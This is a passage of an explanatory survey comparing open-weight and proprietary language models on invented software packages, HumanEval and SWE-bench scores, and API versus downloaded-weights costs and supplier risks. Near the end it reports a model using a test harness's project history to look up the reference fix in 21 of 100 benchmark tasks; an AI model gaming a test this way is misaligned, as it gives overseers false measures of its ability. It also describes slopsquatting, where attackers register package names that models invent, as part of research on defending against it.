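ChatGPT is harder to compare because it differed from GPT-3 in both pretraining and tuning. In an early evaluation, Bang and colleagues tested it on 23 public datasets covering eight kinds of language task. According to *Summary of ChatGPT-Related Research and Perspective Towards the Future* (2023), it did poorly on multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts, so a model can recall each fact correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

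### Invented software packages

Software can check a package name in seconds, while checking a historical claim takes research. Packages are bundles of code that programmers build on, published by other people in registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A command such as "pip install" followed by a name downloads the package and can run its code.

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a developer who asks for Python code to store passwords safely and gets a program that uses "securehashlib", a plausible name for a package that did not exist. Almost anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker could publish a password-stealing package called securehashlib and wait for developers to install it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

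Spracklen and colleagues ran the largest early study of invented packages, with 576,000 code samples from 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Together, the models invented 205,474 different package names. The 21.7% average does not cover GPT-J or CodeGen, which were too old to be included.

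Averages for open-weight models hide large differences. Krishna and colleagues tested ten of them and GPT-4o, and counted the share of prompts that led to at least one invented package. These are some of their results:

| Model | Parameters | Python | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | not published | 3.5% | 1.8% | 11.0% |
| Nemotron (from Llama 3.1 70B) | 70 billion | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
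| Dracarys (from Llama 3.1 70B) | 70 billion | 2.4% | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 25.9% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 5.5% | 11.4% | 28.8% |
| StarCoder2 | 15 billion | 27.0% | 14.5% | 31.7% |
| Granite 3.0 | 8 billion | 46.2% | 24.6% | 42.9% |

Larger models generally invented fewer packages, but further training can also make a large difference. Nemotron and Dracarys are both further-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B, and both had far lower rates than the original in Python. Nemotron had a lower rate than GPT-4o in two of the three languages. A low rate could also mean that a model uses few outside packages, which this measure does not track.

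Models built for programming invented Python packages in 30% of cases on average, compared with 15% for general models. The coding models tested were mostly small, so size may explain part of this difference. Models that scored higher on HumanEval, the 164 Python problems OpenAI used to test Codex, tended to invent fewer packages.

### The 2026 replication

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran Spracklen and colleagues' prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. In November, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries, using two methods for each registry and repeating the checks a day later. Churilov counted a name as invented only if no package with that name existed when the model produced it.

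| Model | Weights | Invented share of packages mentioned | Responses with an invented package | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Proprietary | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Proprietary | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Proprietary | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

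GPT-5.4-mini is worst by one measure and best by the other. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and a response without code can't contain an invented package.

Churilov concludes that the gap between open-weight and proprietary models has disappeared among leading models. The only evidence for this is DeepSeek V3.2, the one open-weight model of the five. Churilov used it through DeepSeek's API, which returned the name of a newer model for some requests, so it is slightly uncertain which model was tested. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier release, has about 600 billion parameters, roughly 100 times as many as GPT-J. The result is therefore weak evidence about the smaller models that people run on their own computers, which Churilov notes may still have rates like those of 2024.

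Proprietary models show less sign of progress. Their rates of 3.6% to 5.0% look slightly better than the earlier study's 5.2% average, but the counting has changed. Churilov's first versions reported 4.6% to 6.1% for the same responses. Corrections then lowered the rates by about a fifth. The largest correction concerned packages whose name in code differs from their name in the registry. For example, a Python program imports "cv2" after the user installs "opencv-python". Churilov had followed the earlier study's method for finding names, so the 2024 averages may include some of the same errors. Even if those averages were a fifth too high, the open-model average would still have been about 17%, far above DeepSeek's 4.8%.

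### How attackers can use the names

An attacker gains most from a package name that many models invent. Churilov found 104 invented names that all five models had produced, and 54 of them were one character away from the name of a real package. Outsiders could not register all 104, because the registries block some names and reserve others for particular organisations.

Within about six months, people had registered real packages under 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or people trying to stop attackers from using the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware.

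Churilov had accidentally made the list of shared names public in April, which tested whether publication attracts attackers. One of the 104 published names was registered by November, about the same rate as for unpublished names. However, the groups were small, so the test could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

People who run open-weight models themselves have to provide their own protection. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a checker for this purpose and tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on 300 Python requests. After one retry, the model's code still contained a suspicious package for 28.7% of the requests. This figure isn't comparable with Churilov's because 105 of the requests were designed to provoke mistakes. The rate was zero on routine data-engineering tasks and 73% on the most deliberate traps.

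Looking names up in PyPI caught only half of the suspicious packages. The other half existed, but the checker flagged them for details such as having few maintainers or no link to a GitHub page. Some may be harmless, but checking only that a name exists would miss a package that an attacker had already registered. Switching to a larger model from the same family helped little. When Llama 3.1 8B failed, Raj and Sahu passed the request to Llama 3.3 70B, which produced clean code in 14 of 85 cases.

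## How well the models write code

Researchers can measure how well a model writes code by running its programs, without asking people to judge them. The usual test for GPT-J, CodeGen and Codex was HumanEval, which OpenAI published alongside Codex in 2021.

### HumanEval and pass@k

Each of HumanEval's 164 problems gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, often with examples. The model writes the rest, and software runs the result against an average of 7.7 tests. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on GitHub, which contains solutions to many published programming puzzles.

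The problems vary widely in difficulty. One asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and the 12-billion-parameter Codex got it right 90% of the time. Another asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, which Codex got right 17% of the time. A third asks for a function to decode text that another function encoded by shuffling each group of three letters, and Codex got it right 0.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory programming course to solve more of the problems than Codex did.

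A model can solve a problem on one try and fail on the next, because the software picks tokens partly at random. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and calculated how often a random selection of *k* would include a correct one, which leaves less to luck than generating and checking only *k* programs.

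Suppose a model writes *n* programs and *c* of them are correct. There are C(n, k) ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. A selection fails only if all *k* programs come from the n − c incorrect ones, which can happen in C(n − c, k) ways. Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability of failure, so:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The model's score is the average of this value over all the problems. If 2 of 10 programs are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten and 56 ways to choose five from the eight incorrect ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Treating the five tries as independent, each with a 20% chance of success, gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.

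The scores also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. A low temperature suits pass@1, while a higher one produces more varied programs, which improves the chance that at least one of 100 will work. Researchers usually try several temperatures and report the best score for each *k*.

A high pass@100 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 100 programs works. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra fine-tuning, solved 37.7% of the problems when it generated one program for each. With 100 programs per problem, it solved 77.5% when the tests were used to choose the best one, but 44.5% when the choice was made without tests, by taking the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token.

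### What each stage of CodeGen's training added

Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) trained the CodeGen models in three stages and tested them after each one. They used the Pile first, then open-source code in C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python, and finally Python code from GitHub. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval for each of the four model sizes.

| Training so far | 350 million | 2.7 billion | 6.1 billion | 16.1 billion |
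|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.1% | 6.7% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| + code in six languages | 6.7% | 14.5% | 18.2% | 18.3% |
| + Python only | 12.8% | 23.7% | 26.1% | 29.3% |

GPT-J scored 11.6%, close to the 10.4% of the CodeGen model of about the same size trained on the same data. (OpenAI's paper lists GPT-J's score as 11.4% in its summary and 11.6% in its results table.) Training that CodeGen model on more code raised its score by almost 16 points, while increasing its size from 6.1 to 16.1 billion parameters without the extra code added only 4 points. After the Python training stage, even the 350-million-parameter CodeGen did slightly better than GPT-J, although GPT-J is 17 times its size.

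On Python problems, unlike on general language tests, the choice of training data mattered more than scale, at least for models of these sizes. Each training stage also added computation, and Nijkamp and colleagues did not train a comparison model on more English text, so some of the gain may come from longer training. That share is probably small, because OpenAI's GPT models of similar size, whose data had no separate source of code, solved almost none of the problems.

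OpenAI trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python. Models that started from GPT-3 learned faster than models that started from scratch, but did not end up better. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Python dataset may have been so large that the earlier training on ordinary text no longer made a difference.

### CodeGen and the Codex models

Nijkamp and colleagues compared CodeGen with the Codex model in OpenAI's 2021 paper and with three later Codex models available through OpenAI's API. They took the scores for those three from another research group.

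| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex (2021 paper) | 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| CodeGen, Python version | 16.1 billion | 29.3% | 49.9% | 75.0% |
| code-cushman-001 | not published | 33.5% | 54.3% | 77.4% |
| code-davinci-001 | not published | 39.0% | 60.6% | 84.1% |
| code-davinci-002 | not published | 47.0% | 74.9% | 92.1% |

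CodeGen matched the version of Codex described in OpenAI's paper, but code-davinci-002, the best model OpenAI was selling by then, solved 18 percentage points more of the problems on the first try. Code-davinci-002 is a base model, so its lead must have come from pretraining rather than instruction tuning. OpenAI has not published the model's size or training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

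Someone with good tests could make up for CodeGen's lower accuracy than code-davinci-002 by running it several times on each problem and keeping a program that passes. With ten tries per problem, CodeGen solved 49.9% of the problems, slightly more than code-davinci-002 solved with one. GPT-J solved only 27.7% with 100 tries, so most of the problems were beyond its ability.

### Requests with several steps

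HumanEval's problems are short, and these models did much worse as requests got longer. Chen and colleagues tested this by combining simple instructions such as "convert the string to lowercase" and "remove every third character". Each added instruction cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three. Codex also made mistakes about which operation applied to which variable. When asked to subtract 4 from both *x* and *w*, it changed only *x*.

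Salesforce's researchers suspected that a model would do better if the user gave it a problem one step at a time. They wrote a benchmark of 115 problems, each with at least three steps and five sets of test inputs. One problem is to extract the user name from an email address. At each step, the model receives the earlier instructions and the code it wrote for them, and adds more code. The benchmark software then runs all the code as one program.

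On one benchmark, GPT-J passed 18.9% of the time, the largest CodeGen model 47.3% and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 59.9%. CodeGen came closer to OpenAI's model on this benchmark than on HumanEval, but CodeGen's developers wrote this benchmark.

To see whether the steps themselves helped, Nijkamp and colleagues joined each problem's instructions into a single request and tested CodeGen again:

| CodeGen, Python version | All steps in one request | One step at a time |
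|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 5.8% | 17.0% |
| 2.7 billion | 25.4% | 38.7% |
| 6.1 billion | 28.5% | 43.5% |
| 16.1 billion | 38.7% | 47.3% |

CodeGen received the same instructions whether they came one step at a time or all at once, so the improvement from splitting them came from writing some code after each step. The 2.7-billion-parameter model given one step at a time had the same pass rate as the 16.1-billion-parameter model given everything at once. On easy problems, splitting the request made almost no difference to the two larger models.

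The largest CodeGen model's pass rate on the benchmark was 30.3% after training on the Pile, fell to 26.3% after training on code in six languages, and rose to 47.3% after the final stage. The drop complicates Nijkamp and colleagues' conclusion that performance improves with more data. It might have occurred because the middle stage contained five languages that the benchmark does not use, and perhaps less of the plain English in which the instructions are written.

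### Stricter tests

A handful of tests can miss a bug. In one HumanEval problem, the task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python data type that does not keep order. The function was wrong, but it passed all of HumanEval's tests for that problem.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, software that adds tests automatically. It used ChatGPT to generate about 30 difficult inputs from each problem's reference solution, then made about 1,000 more by changing these slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A program passes if its output matches the reference solution's on every input. The added inputs raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6,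 by the paper's count, to 764.

Comparing outputs this way works only if the reference solutions are correct, and 18 of OpenAI's were not. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One function for checking dates rejected 31 December because its author had left out a pair of brackets. Liu and colleagues rewrote the solutions before testing any models.

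The table shows the share of problems each model solved with a single program, for which the software always picked the most likely token:

| Model | Original tests | With EvalPlus tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| CodeGen 16B | 32.9% | 26.8% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
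| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |

Every model solved fewer problems with the stricter tests. ChatGPT solved about six times as many problems as GPT-J with either set of tests, so weak tests don't explain the gap between them.

The stricter tests changed the ranking near the top. Phind-CodeLlama and WizardCoder-CodeLlama are open-weight models that other developers made by further training CodeLlama, Meta's model for code. Both beat ChatGPT on the stricter tests, though neither had on the original ones. Liu and colleagues present this as a case where poor tests had produced the wrong ranking.

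That conclusion rests on very few problems. WizardCoder's 1.2-point lead over ChatGPT is two problems out of 164, and Phind's lead is six. The ranking also depends on how the software picks tokens. When Liu and colleagues sampled many programs at random instead, Phind led ChatGPT even on the original tests, by 71.6% to 69.4%, and WizardCoder trailed ChatGPT on both sets. They sampled ChatGPT at only one temperature, 0.8, but used the best result from four temperatures for the open-weight models, so ChatGPT might have scored higher at another temperature. A safer conclusion is that the best open-weight coding models had become about as good as ChatGPT at writing short Python functions.

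### How far instruction tuning lifted CodeGen

Instruction tuning barely changed GPT-J's scores on tests of knowledge and simple reasoning, but CodeGen's score on HumanEval rose much more. In *Model Card for instruct-codegen-16B*, the Hugging Face user sahil2801 reports tuning the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen on 250,000 requests with answers, none of them generated with a commercial model's API. The tuned model scored 37.1% on HumanEval.

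Tuning doubled the score, from 18.3%, of the CodeGen version trained on six languages. The tuned model outscored CodeGen's Python version (29.3%) and OpenAI's code-cushman-001 (33.5%), but scored 10 points lower than the untuned code-davinci-002.

OpenAI's experiment with Codex-S suggests why tuning helped. Files on GitHub contain settings, stored data and much else besides short functions that match a description. Chen and colleagues therefore collected about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview practice sites, and about 40,000 functions from projects with automatic tests. They dropped any problem that Codex could not solve in 100 tries, since its description might be unclear. Further training on the rest raised the 12-billion-parameter model's score from 28.8% to 37.7%, and the average gain across all sizes was 6.5 points.

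Much of the gain probably comes from training on problems like those in the test, as it did for short factual answers in Gudibande and colleagues' experiment. Training on general conversations seems to improve coding little. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chat model tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, solved 16.5% of HumanEval, while CodeGen with 2.7 billion parameters and no instruction tuning solved 24.4%.

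Tuning may also have brought out abilities that CodeGen already had. Before tuning, the six-language version solved 50.8% of the problems at least once in 100 tries, so it would not have needed to learn much more about programming to solve 37% of them on the first try.

The 37.1% comes only from the developer's own test. The model card does not specify how much of the tuning data was Python or whether any of it resembled HumanEval's problems, so learning to follow instructions may explain only part of the result.

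Other open-weight models improved in the same way:

- Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues tuned StarCoder, a 16-billion-parameter model for code, on changes that programmers had saved on GitHub together with a short description of each. It reached 46.2%, the best result at the time for a model not trained on OpenAI's outputs. Liu and colleagues had measured about 32% for StarCoder without tuning.
- WizardCoder-15B, also based on StarCoder, reached 57.0%, according to a comparison by Salesforce. Its tuning data did come partly from OpenAI's models.
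- Salesforce's own later model, CodeGen2.5, scored 36.2% after instruction tuning with only 7 billion parameters, about the same as the tuned 16-billion-parameter CodeGen.

The base model and the choice of tuning data both affected how well the models wrote code. Tuned CodeGen was about as good as the Codex models of 2021. Matching ChatGPT took a newer and larger base model, CodeLlama 34B, and further training that raised its score by about 20 points.

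### Security flaws in generated code

A program can pass every test and still be unsafe. Suppose a model writes a function that looks up a customer by name and builds its database query by pasting in whatever the user typed. The function returns the right customer for every ordinary name, but an attacker could type a fragment of a query instead and read the whole database. HumanEval and EvalPlus check only the output, so both would count this function as correct.

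Models learn to write code from public repositories, which include flawed code. Chen and colleagues found that Codex also matched the quality of the code in its prompt. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it could otherwise, even when told to write correct code. The effect was stronger in larger models, just as larger GPT-3 models repeated popular misconceptions more often. A programmer who uses such a model in an insecure project may therefore get insecure suggestions, although the experiment measured bugs in general, not security.

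*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) tested GitHub Copilot on unfinished programs in which a careless completion would create a well-known type of security flaw. Copilot often wrote vulnerable code. CodeLMSec, a later benchmark, found prompts for both CodeGen and ChatGPT that led them to write vulnerable code, so instruction tuning had not removed the problem. Both studies used situations where flaws were likely, so their results do not give the rate of flaws in everyday use.

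Salesforce did not try to stop CodeGen from writing insecure code. Nijkamp and colleagues warned that its programs might contain vulnerabilities and that nobody should use the models in applications before dealing with the risk. OpenAI's researchers recommended human oversight and were particularly concerned that beginners might trust code because it looked right. Users of either company's models had to check the code themselves, including whether the packages it named existed.

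### Why HumanEval no longer separates the best models

GPT-4 solved 145 of HumanEval's 164 problems in 2023, which left only 19 more for later models to solve. A score of 90% has a margin of error of nearly 5 points in either direction, so the test cannot rank two models that score around 90%. OpenAI published the problems and solutions in 2021, so newer models may well have seen them in training. Above all, HumanEval does not test the ability to change a large existing project, which is what most professional programming involves.

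SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real projects. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request on GitHub that a programmer has since resolved. The model gets the text of the report and the project as it was before the fix, and must work out which files to change. Software then runs tests that failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it, and tests that should pass both before and after. The model isn't given the tests, and its changes must pass all of them.

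In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers select 500 of the clearer tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. This set was the standard measure until OpenAI recommended dropping it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a task's ID.

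OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its developer, Scale Labs, says it has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences, such as the GPL, may discourage companies from training on the code. Another 276 come from 18 private codebases belonging to startups. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that the public tasks cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, while SWE-bench Verified has only Python. On average, a task requires changes to about 107 lines in four files.

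### Open-weight and proprietary models in 2026

Morph, a company that sells access to open-weight models, keeps a list of SWE-bench Pro scores. These are some of the scores on it in November 2026, nearly all reported by the models' own developers:

| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Proprietary | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Proprietary | 80.0% |
| Beam 1.0 | Open | 66.1% |
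| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proprietary | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Open | 62.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 58.6% |

The best open-weight model scores 24 points below the best proprietary one, but slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol. HumanEval could not show a gap this large between such strong models.

Scores like these depend on the harness as well as the model. A harness is the software that lets a model work on a project by opening files, running commands and seeing the results, and developers design harnesses to suit their own models. OpenAI reported 56.4% for GPT-5.2 Codex, but Scale measured 41.0% with its own harness. Meta's proprietary Muse Spark 1.1 has the highest score on Scale's list, 61.5%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder, has 38.7%. That is a similar gap, but the list is missing many of the newest models, and Scale tested its top three with a different harness from the rest.

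Models can also find the answers during a test. In March 2026 a user reported that one test harness gave models access to each project's full history, including the programmer's fix. Claude Opus 4.6 had used this history to look up the solution in 21 of 100 tasks. The harness's maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale has not stated which version of the harness produced its scores.

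SWE-bench Pro may also make open-weight models look weaker than they are, because Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published no score on it for its large open-weight model Kimi K3. In October 2026 Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's download page, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 450 times as many as GPT-J. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives the company's comparison with two proprietary models:

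| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon (long coding tasks) | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a command line) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |

Moonshot combined its own test results with scores published elsewhere, and the test harnesses differed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis independently measured Kimi at 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which supports the claim that Kimi is close to Opus 5.5 on that test. Kimi is far behind both on scientific computing.

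Kimi also shows that training after pretraining can do much more now than it did for GPT-J. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more of this later training, mainly reinforcement learning in hundreds of areas of work. Artificial Analysis measured 13% for Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 54 points higher with no new pretraining run. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the score rose only from 59% to 61%. The later training seems to have improved the model's ability to carry out long series of actions, such as running a program, reading the error and trying again, more than its knowledge.

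A model's general ranking is a poor guide to how well it writes code. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven fields but called it bad at software engineering.

Scores fall further on code that models cannot have seen. On SWE-bench Pro's private codebases, GPT-5.4 dropped from 59.1% to 43.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.9% to 23.4%. The private tasks may be harder, so familiarity with the public code may not explain the whole drop. All 14 models that Morph lists for these tasks are proprietary, so the size of the gap between open and proprietary models on private code is unknown. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a test on code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, solving 38.8%. Because the test had only ten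 tasks, it is better evidence of how difficult such work is than of which model is best at it.

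## Paid API access compared with holding the weights

OpenAI's models scored higher on most tests, but a user choosing between API access and downloaded weights also had to consider cost, privacy and how long a model would stay available. A company that built a product on OpenAI's API needed OpenAI to keep selling the same model at a price it could afford. If it downloaded GPT-J or CodeGen instead, it could keep the model indefinitely, but had to find the hardware and run the model without help.

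### What each kind of user can do

| | OpenAI's API in March 2023 | GPT-J on the user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|
| See inside the model | No, only its text and, for some models, token probabilities | Yes, every parameter and intermediate result |
| Train it further | Only GPT-3 base models, on OpenAI's servers | Yes, by any method |
| Run it offline | No | Yes |
| Keep one version | Until OpenAI retires it | As long as the user keeps the file |
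| Keep text private | OpenAI receives it and by default stores it for 30 days | Text can stay on the user's machines |
| Safeguards against misuse | OpenAI's filters and monitoring | Whatever the user adds |
| Hardware needed | None | A processor with more than 12 GB of memory |

OpenAI's original API returned enough token probabilities for EleutherAI to test davinci on HellaSwag, but the chat API did not. In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* listed log probabilities as a gap the company was still working to close, although chat already made up 97% of API use of its GPT models.

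Customers who fine-tuned a GPT-3 model could use the result only through the API. Microsoft, which also sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, charged $24 an hour to train curie and a further hourly fee to host the tuned model, according to its *Azure OpenAI Legacy Pricing*. Databricks, by contrast, had tuned GPT-J for less than $30 in total and could run the result anywhere. OpenAI is now closing its self-service fine-tuning. According to its schedule, it stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027.

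API customers also had to trust people they didn't know with their text. In May 2021, about 100 passages from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, appeared on the message board 4chan. OpenAI traced the leak to a contractor at a company used by its data-labelling vendor. The contractor was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. AI Dungeon's developer says OpenAI had passed on players' stories without the developer's knowledge or permission. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training on API customers' data unless they opted in.

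Holding the weights would not have protected these players from every leak. That spring, one of them found a flaw in the game's own software that made every story public, and used it to download several hundred thousand of them.

Some companies host open-weight models and sell access to them. The Decoder reported that in 2022 a service called Eteria charged 4 cents per 1,000 tokens for BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3, and that OpenAI had until shortly before then charged 6 cents for davinci. Eteria's customers still sent their text to someone else's servers, but they could have moved to another host or run BLOOM themselves if Eteria had closed or raised its prices.

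### What GPT-3 and GPT-J cost to run

GPT-J's 12 gigabytes of weights fit on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models. GPT-3's 350 gigabytes would need at least five 80-gigabyte GPUs, but OpenAI's customers didn't have to buy or manage them.

OpenAI announced API prices that would apply from October 2020. TNW reported a free trial and two main plans, one at $100 a month for 2 million tokens, or roughly 3,000 pages, and one at $400 a month for 10 million. These work out at 5 and 4 cents per 1,000 tokens. Customers who used up their allowance paid 8 or 6 cents for each further 1,000. TNW expected these prices to keep out most hobbyists.

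In March 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo at 0.2 cents per 1,000 tokens, so the 2 million tokens that had cost $100 now cost $4. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributes the low price to a 90% cut in the cost of running ChatGPT since December. The new model cost a tenth as much as text-davinci-003, and early testers had switched between the two with only small changes to their prompts.

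To see when renting a GPU for GPT-J would have been cheaper than the API, suppose that a suitable GPU cost $1 an hour, or $24 a day. Renting pays once the same number of tokens would cost more than $24 through the API:

break-even tokens per day = 1,000 × $24 / (API price per 1,000 tokens)

| Model and price | Price per 1,000 tokens | Break-even tokens per day | Average per second |
|---|---|---|---|
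| GPT-3, $100 plan of 2020 | 5 cents | 480,000 | 6 |
| davinci, after a price cut in 2022 | 2 cents | 1.2 million | 14 |
| curie, Azure legacy price | 0.2 cents | 12 million | 139 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, March 2023 | 0.2 cents | 12 million | 139 |

At a rental price of $2 an hour, these volumes double. The calculation excludes the wages of whoever keeps the server running.

The fairest comparison is with curie, because GPT-J performed about as well. One GPU could probably handle 139 tokens a second, but only by serving several users at once. The GPU has to read all 12 gigabytes of weights from its memory to generate each token, so a chip that reads 600 gigabytes a second can produce at most 50 tokens a second for one user. With many users, a single pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. Prompts also make 139 tokens a second easier to reach, because the API charges for their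 tokens too and a GPU can process all the tokens in a prompt together. Renting a GPU therefore suited a service with steady traffic, while someone who sent a few hundred requests a day would have paid for a mostly idle chip.

Some of OpenAI's customers did have that much traffic. When GPT-J came out, more than 300 apps used GPT-3 and together produced 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat. The average was about 15 million words per app, although a few large apps probably produced most of the total.

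After March 2023, cost was rarely a good reason to choose GPT-J. For the price of curie, customers could use gpt-3.5-turbo, which solved about six times as many HumanEval problems as GPT-J. OpenAI also offered to reserve hardware for individual customers, which it estimated could make sense above about 450 million tokens a day, or $900 a day at the normal price. Few GPT-J users can have used nearly that many.

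### Microsoft's exclusive licence

On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) assured customers that the deal would not affect their access to the API, and customers did keep it. But no third company could now license the model itself, and OpenAI's own API ran on Microsoft's cloud. When Microsoft later sold the models through Azure as well, it charged 2 cents per 1,000 tokens for davinci, the same as OpenAI. GPT-J's licence, in contrast, allows any number of companies to host the model and compete on price.

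### AI Dungeon's filters

AI Dungeon shows what could happen to a business with only one supplier. The Utah startup Latitude launched the game in December 2019 using GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had released, and added GPT-3 in July 2020. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI found through a new monitoring system in April 2021 that some players were getting the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and asked Latitude to act immediately.

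Latitude agreed with the ban on this material, but in a later account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, it objects to how it had to enforce the ban. It could either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games. OpenAI was its only supplier of language models, and Latitude believed it might be shut down if it did not comply.

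Latitude built a filter in a hurry, and it worked badly. Some players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. The software banned some players by mistake, and until August 2021 staff read stories that players had considered private. Both Latitude's fine-tuning data and OpenAI's base model contained unsafe material, so the model sometimes wrote unsafe text itself, and some players lost their accounts over it.

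Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) reports that Latitude and OpenAI agreed that August that a request that triggered OpenAI's filter would no longer stop the game. Latitude sent it to one of its own models instead. The company later changed its main supplier and redesigned the game so that it no longer depends on a single supplier.

Some players left for NovelAI, a writing service that launched in late April 2021, around the time Latitude turned on its filter. It promised encrypted stories and let new users load their old ones. On 16 June, the month of GPT-J's release, NovelAI introduced Sigurd, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on novels and short stories. CoreWeave, which supplied NovelAI's GPUs, reported 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers. AI Dungeon had only about 20,000 players a day. CoreWeave's figures come from an advertisement for its services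 and do not show how many users came from AI Dungeon.

NovelAI still needed a GPU supplier, but it could have moved its model to another one. No model developer could force it to adopt a filter at short notice. No company like OpenAI was watching for the material that had started the dispute either, so NovelAI alone was responsible for preventing it.

### The withdrawal of Codex

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the Codex models on its API that Thursday. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 computer science papers since August 2021 with "Codex" in their abstracts. This count is rough, since some of those papers may only mention Codex and other papers may have used it without naming it in the abstract. The shutdown would prevent other researchers from repeating many published experiments. If they used a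 newer model and got a different result, they could not tell whether the paper was wrong or the change of model had caused the difference.

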